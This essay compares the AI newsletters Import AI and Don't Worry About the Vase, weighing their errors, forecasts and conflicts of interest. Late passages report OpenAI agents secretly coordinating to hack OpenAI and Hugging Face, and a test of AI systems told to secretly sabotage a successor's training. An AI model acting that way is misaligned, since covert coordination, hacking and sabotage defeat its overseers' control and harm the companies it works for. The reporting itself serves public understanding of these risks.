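Mowshowitz sometimes raises money directly on the blog. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz and Balsa Research, 2026) is an appeal for $650,000 for Balsa, a small policy group that he helps with advice and fundraising. Balsa was mostly one person until May 2026 and now also has a maritime policy analyst in Washington.

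Recommenders don't have to write a weekly newsletter. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the well-known podcast The Cognitive Revolution, was a recommender in the same round as Mowshowitz, and joked that he writes less than 2% as much. He calls Mowshowitz's blog "essential". Both men had spent years showing in public how they judge AI organisations, which is useful evidence for anyone deciding whom to trust with a grant.

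In the same interview, Mowshowitz explained why he found it hard to support charities that try to improve relations between the United States and China. He said a policy group can appear to achieve nothing for ten years and then suddenly matter, or it can believe it is achieving something when it isn't. He asked whether he, or the group itself, would know if it were having no effect. The same questions apply to a newsletter that hopes to influence policy.

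### The newsletter or the job

Clark would have influence without Import AI. In April 2026, he spoke at a business summit held alongside the IMF's spring meetings. *Anthropic's Jack Clark on the Architecture of Intelligence* (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026) describes him as a co-founder of Anthropic and its Head of Public Benefit. Sacks aimed his attack at Anthropic. No official or lab employee in any of these cases credits either newsletter with a particular decision.

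The clearest testimony to the newsletter's value comes from the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Politico*, commenting on an interview in which Clark predicted very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Willison tends to ignore such statements, especially from AI labs that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but he takes Clark more seriously than many other sources because of the "excellent long-running newsletter". Import AI therefore offset some of the doubt that Clark's job raised for Willison, though he didn't say that it had led him to do anything differently.

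Clark had written only three issues when he announced that he was going to OpenAI, so his influence before and after joining a lab can't be compared. Mowshowitz is a better comparison because he has never had a lab affiliation in this work. His standing among grantmakers and readers must therefore come largely from his writing and the people he has met through it.

An experiment could separate the newsletter's effect from that of Clark's job more cleanly. Clark covers only a few papers a week and must often hesitate between several. For a year, he could list papers he would be equally happy to cover and pick from them at random. Researchers could then compare how often the papers he covered and those he left out were downloaded, cited, and mentioned in government reports. Clark would have the same job throughout, so any difference would come from the newsletter.

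## Errors, short shelf life and conflicts of interest

Mowshowitz tells his readers to expect mistakes. On the introductory page of Don't Worry About the Vase, he explains that he can't fully check everything if he is to publish quickly and keep the blog free. He often corrects posts after they go out, and he isn't sure whether he makes too many errors or too few. A writer can make too few because removing more errors means checking for longer, and at some point the delay hurts readers more than the errors would.

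He makes most corrections only on the website, so people who read a post by email see the original version. He may also mention an error in a later post if it matters a lot to the person who reported it. He flags stories from doubtful sources or holds them back. He edits quotations for length and readability, usually without marking the changes, and advises readers to check the original where it matters.

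### Corrections and slips

On 12 November 2026, a section heading in *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stated as fact that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a Chinese spy. A week later, Mowshowitz repeated the charge but added that "technically we need to say alleged". The word "technically" suggests that he still believed it. Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese asset, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026).

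Clark made a much smaller correction in 2016. In the fourth issue of Import AI, he wondered why no website would enlarge his photos with a neural network for a small fee. After publishing, he added a note that one already did.

Some slips remain in the published newsletters. In issue 478, from October 2026, Clark covered Mirendil, a startup where one researcher had trained a coding model in three and a half months. He wrote that the improvement in a larger model was "in line with our scaling trends". Clark doesn't work for Mirendil, so he presumably copied the sentence from the company's announcement and forgot the quotation marks. The slip is harmless, but it shows that a weekly writer often has to rely on a company's own claims about how good its product is.

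Overstatement matters more. Clark (2026) wrote in a headline in *Import AI 481* that AI systems were getting good at sub-contracting "to make themselves better". In the test he covered, AI agents had up to $200 per task for computing time and data, which they used to train separate models for jobs such as generating screenshots. The agents improved those models but not themselves. Clark described the method and gave the scores, so a careful reader could notice the difference, but someone who read only the headline would think AI had come closer to improving itself than the test showed.

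### How quickly the news goes out of date

Even accurate coverage can become outdated within days. In October 2026 Mowshowitz wrote a long post on the safety documents for Google's new model, Gemini 4 Argon. Two weeks after Argon came out, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which looked far better. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) admitted that Carbon "largely invalidates" his post, though he could still use the post as a starting point for looking at Carbon. Most people didn't have access to Carbon yet, so he couldn't test it.

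It happened again in November, when he introduced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 12th as the world's most powerful model. By the 19th, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it on one of the main indexes. In the same issue he reported that Nvidia was looking for a new chief executive, but on the 26th Mowshowitz had to report that President Trump had stepped in to reinstate the old one.

People who read every week will see these updates, but people who find an old issue through a search engine may not. Clark's coverage of benchmarks has the same problem. ProgramBench tests whether AI systems can rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy. When it came out in May 2026, every model scored 0%. Clark returned to it in October because Claude Opus 5.5 had rebuilt 18.5% of the programs perfectly. His explanation of the test is still useful even as the scores change.

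### The length of the roundups

LessWrong lists the reading time of Mowshowitz's 3 December roundup as 78 minutes, and he usually publishes four other posts a week. In November 2025 he discussed the complaint that nobody reads long blog posts, and suspected there was some truth in the half-serious reply that writers may as well make them longer. He thought writers should either make a post as short as possible or include everything.

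He has two other defences. Short pieces take him much more work per word because he struggles to fit everything in, and an article of 500 to 800 words "takes forever". He also thinks some passages have to exist even though most people will skip them. If a reader is handed a ten-page paper and asks what it is trying to say, the writer can answer in a sentence, and the reader will take that sentence more seriously because the ten pages are there.

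This is a good argument for a reference work but a less convincing one for a weekly newsletter, because readers first have to work out which parts they can skip. *AI #194* had 35 headings without the usual notes or bold type, although its introduction named the week's three big stories. Mowshowitz also announced in the introduction that he would give a talk at a conference in Washington on how to keep up with AI with limited time.

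Transformer, a weekly on AI and politics, makes the opposite choice and starts with three bullet points under the words "Need to know". One of them in the 6 November issue, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), reported METR's estimate that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year. Mowshowitz gave METR's report a whole post and then wrote in the next roundup that people had changed their forecasts too much in response. A bullet point has no room for that assessment, which may be more useful to readers than the news itself.

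### What a weekly deadline favours

A weekly newsletter depends on events from that week, and test scores are ideal because they come with a date and a number. Six of the 22 items in issues 478 to 482 of Import AI are about tests of AI systems, and three of the five issues open with such an item. Slow changes are harder to cover because they don't happen in any particular week, and researchers seldom announce that something they tried had no effect.

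Clark partly makes up for this by covering old work. In issue 480 he wrote about a 2016 paper by NASA researchers on how to start a self-sustaining industry on the moon. They relied on a forecast that robots would be about as clever as a mouse by 2030 and a monkey by 2040. Clark thinks AI is already around monkey level and approaching human level. Readers are unlikely to notice a ten-year forecasting error like this from weekly news.

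He also covers failures. Issue 479 opens with Realtime-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can play games and use websites while the clock is running. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 36% of the time. When the researchers paused the clock to let models think, success rates were closer to 70% or 80%. But a low score on a new benchmark is still new and countable, so covering it does little to reduce the bias.

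Mowshowitz has a regular section on cases where language models are no use to people. In *AI #193*, he began it by observing that the main reason is still that people aren't using them (Mowshowitz, 2026). He quoted a chief executive who had heard from a large European logistics company that German works councils prevented it from using AI. Someone at OpenAI had met very large companies with no coding agents at all. Because the section appears every week, the roundup can cover slow adoption even when there is no event to report. The evidence is thin, though, because it is mostly remarks that people in the technology industry happened to make on X.

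### How their predictions turned out

In August 2016, Clark correctly predicted that new techniques for manipulating images and video would lead to "new forms of propaganda, art and, of course, memes". Ten years later, Mowshowitz summed up his section on deepfakes by saying the battle over them "was entirely lost".

In 2025 Clark predicted very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, and that prediction also looks good. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, though Realtime-Bench scores show it is still poor at some things most people find easy.

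Clark was less sure about when AI would be able to train its own successor without human help. *Import AI 455* (2026), from May, put the chance at 60% or more by the end of 2028 and 30% for 2027. By October, he thought 2027 had become more likely, so by his own account his May estimate was too cautious. He also expects AI to have more or less solved ProgramBench by the end of 2027, which he defines as "some very high score". If the best model gets 85%, readers could disagree about whether he was right.

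Mowshowitz made a good prediction at the end of October. In *AI #192* he noted that people testing security had carried out most of the important recent hacks, and warned that this was "borrowed time". A week later he reported that hackers had taken billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In the same issue he noted that there had been little reaction to Anthropic's warning that its AI might soon speed up its research dramatically. He was sure the quiet would not last, and within another week METR's report had led many people to move their forecasts earlier.

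Mowshowitz's longer-range predictions seem to have been less accurate. The title of his 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution mentioned "longer timelines". If he did expect powerful AI to take longer than he had thought, the events of 2026 were evidence against that view. By November, he saw "a real and substantial chance" that AI would cause large-scale disruption to people's lives in 2027. He also told readers to be ready for the world to look mostly normal in 2029.

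In the same post he complained about how critics would judge such forecasts. If nothing dramatic happens in 2027, he expects some people to call everyone who thought it possible "discredited". He compared this to the 2016 US election, when the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance of winning and others were 99% sure of Hillary Clinton. He thought Silver should have lost only a little credibility if Clinton had won.

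Mowshowitz is right about the logic, but Silver published percentages, so people could check over many elections whether events he gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. Nobody can check "a real and substantial chance" this way. Clark's 60% and 30% are easier to check, as were the exact numbers in Mowshowitz's Covid forecasts. These are only a few hand-picked predictions, and several are still open, so they don't show which author is the better forecaster.

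### Clark's stake in Anthropic

In September 2026, Clark was on the Forbes list of the 400 richest people in America with $15.5 billion, according to Huxiu's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026). If nearly all of this is Anthropic stock, a 1% change in the company's value changes his wealth by about $155 million.

Clark discloses the connection on Import AI's sign-up page, which identifies him as a co-founder of Anthropic. When he published his IMF lecture in October, he called himself a narrator of what is happening in AI, one of the people behind it, and a translator between communities. He wrote that he was trying to be truthful and "clear about my own culpability", and that this would always be a work in progress. But he doesn't repeat the disclosure where it would be most useful. Issue 480 opens with a quantum computing proof that a startup had found using an unreleased Anthropic model, and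 Clark presents it as a taste of the singularity without mentioning that he co-founded Anthropic.

Clark's coverage of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, is a fair test of whether the stake affects what he writes. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents secretly worked together and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In issue 471, he called the details "very scary" and quoted the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's view that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

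Clark wrote that AI systems in general worried him because they can coordinate better than people, move faster, and sacrifice themselves for the group. He didn't blame OpenAI, a competitor, for carelessness or suggest that Anthropic would have done better. Nor did he discuss whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, which readers might reasonably have wanted to know from one of its founders. David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation, might say that a general warning about AI serves the company better than an attack on OpenAI would. The same issue offered readers places at Clark's evening with the novelist Robin Sloan, and the registration link led to an Anthropic events page.

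The autumn was harder for Clark because the big stories were about Anthropic itself. In late October, the company filed to go public. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Anthropic went public on 19 November.

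Import AI had no item on any of this in issues 478 to 482, published between 26 October and 23 November. Leaving out the share offering may have been innocent, since American securities law limits what a company's insiders can say publicly around a sale of shares, and Import AI is about research in any case.

Clark's silence on METR is more troubling, even if lawyers had a say in that too. He had been writing all year about AI speeding up AI research. In issue 478 he treated Mirendil's one-person project as a sign of this, and in issue 482 he covered a tool that might help China automate the same kind of work. METR had much stronger evidence, from inside a leading lab, and it came with a criticism of the company he helped to found.

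Clark's security coverage has a similar gap. Issue 478 covers the weaknesses that OpenAI found when it attacked its own systems. A few days later, Mowshowitz reported that security testers had got into Anthropic's internal Slack, which he considered the scariest hack of the week. Clark didn't cover the hack in the next four issues.

He does seem fair about what he covers. He reports results in which OpenAI's models come first, such as Realtime-Bench. In issue 481 he described a test in which researchers told AI systems to secretly sabotage the training of a successor, and reported that Claude Opus 5 was one of the two most successful. His stake in Anthropic is therefore more likely to affect which stories he leaves out than how he tells the others. Readers can't correct for omissions by reading Import AI more carefully, so they need another source for news about Anthropic.

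### How Mowshowitz covered the same events

Mowshowitz opened *AI #192* with Anthropic's filing. He was interested in who would control the company and how its message to investors differed from what it said elsewhere. He called Anthropic "a frustrating company" that does many things in tension with one another, and wrote a separate post about this. The following week he led with the warning about faster research that Anthropic had added to the filing, calling it "a highly scary sentence" for a company to put there. A week after that, METR's report was one of his three big stories. On the day of the share sale he was leaving for vacation, so he only joked about having heard of a company called "Anthropic".

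Readers who wanted Anthropic's finances could get them faster from Transformer. Its 30 October issue, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), began with the company's revenue of $16.3 billion and net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Its 20 November issue, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), reported that the sale had valued the company at $1.3 trillion.

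Unlike Clark, Mowshowitz does not work at Anthropic, and he was much harder on the company, even though he likes its products and uses Claude for most of his work.

### Mowshowitz's own interests

Mowshowitz earns money from readers and from consulting. He charges $1,000 an hour with a two-hour minimum, or $500 for non-commercial projects that he thinks are fun and clearly good for the world. Clients can also pay him to write a post. This usually takes him about three hours if he already knows what he wants to say, so a commercial client would pay around $3,000. He says he won't take work that does more harm than good. The page with his fees doesn't name any clients.

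He has also signed confidentiality agreements, though none that stop him from saying they exist. Unlike most journalists, he lets sources take a remark off the record after they have made it. People probably tell him more as a result, but he also sometimes knows things he can't share. Readers can't tell when, because he chooses what to say so that it doesn't reveal secrets.

A writer who depends on readers can feel pressure to tell them what they want to hear. In November 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that if you mainly pursue influence, you end up captured by your audience and have in effect "sold your soul". He was glad he didn't have to write for paid subscriptions, and accepted that he had fewer readers as a result. Still, he avoids some subjects because writing about them would make enemies or give people a reason to dismiss his views on other subjects.

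His views on AI risk may matter more than the money. He thinks AI could kill everyone, recommends grants to groups that are trying to prevent it, and has built his reputation on taking the danger seriously. If the danger turned out to be small, he would have to retract a lot. He is open about all this. One section of *AI #192* was headed "Stop It", and in the accompanying note he told AI companies to stop building it.
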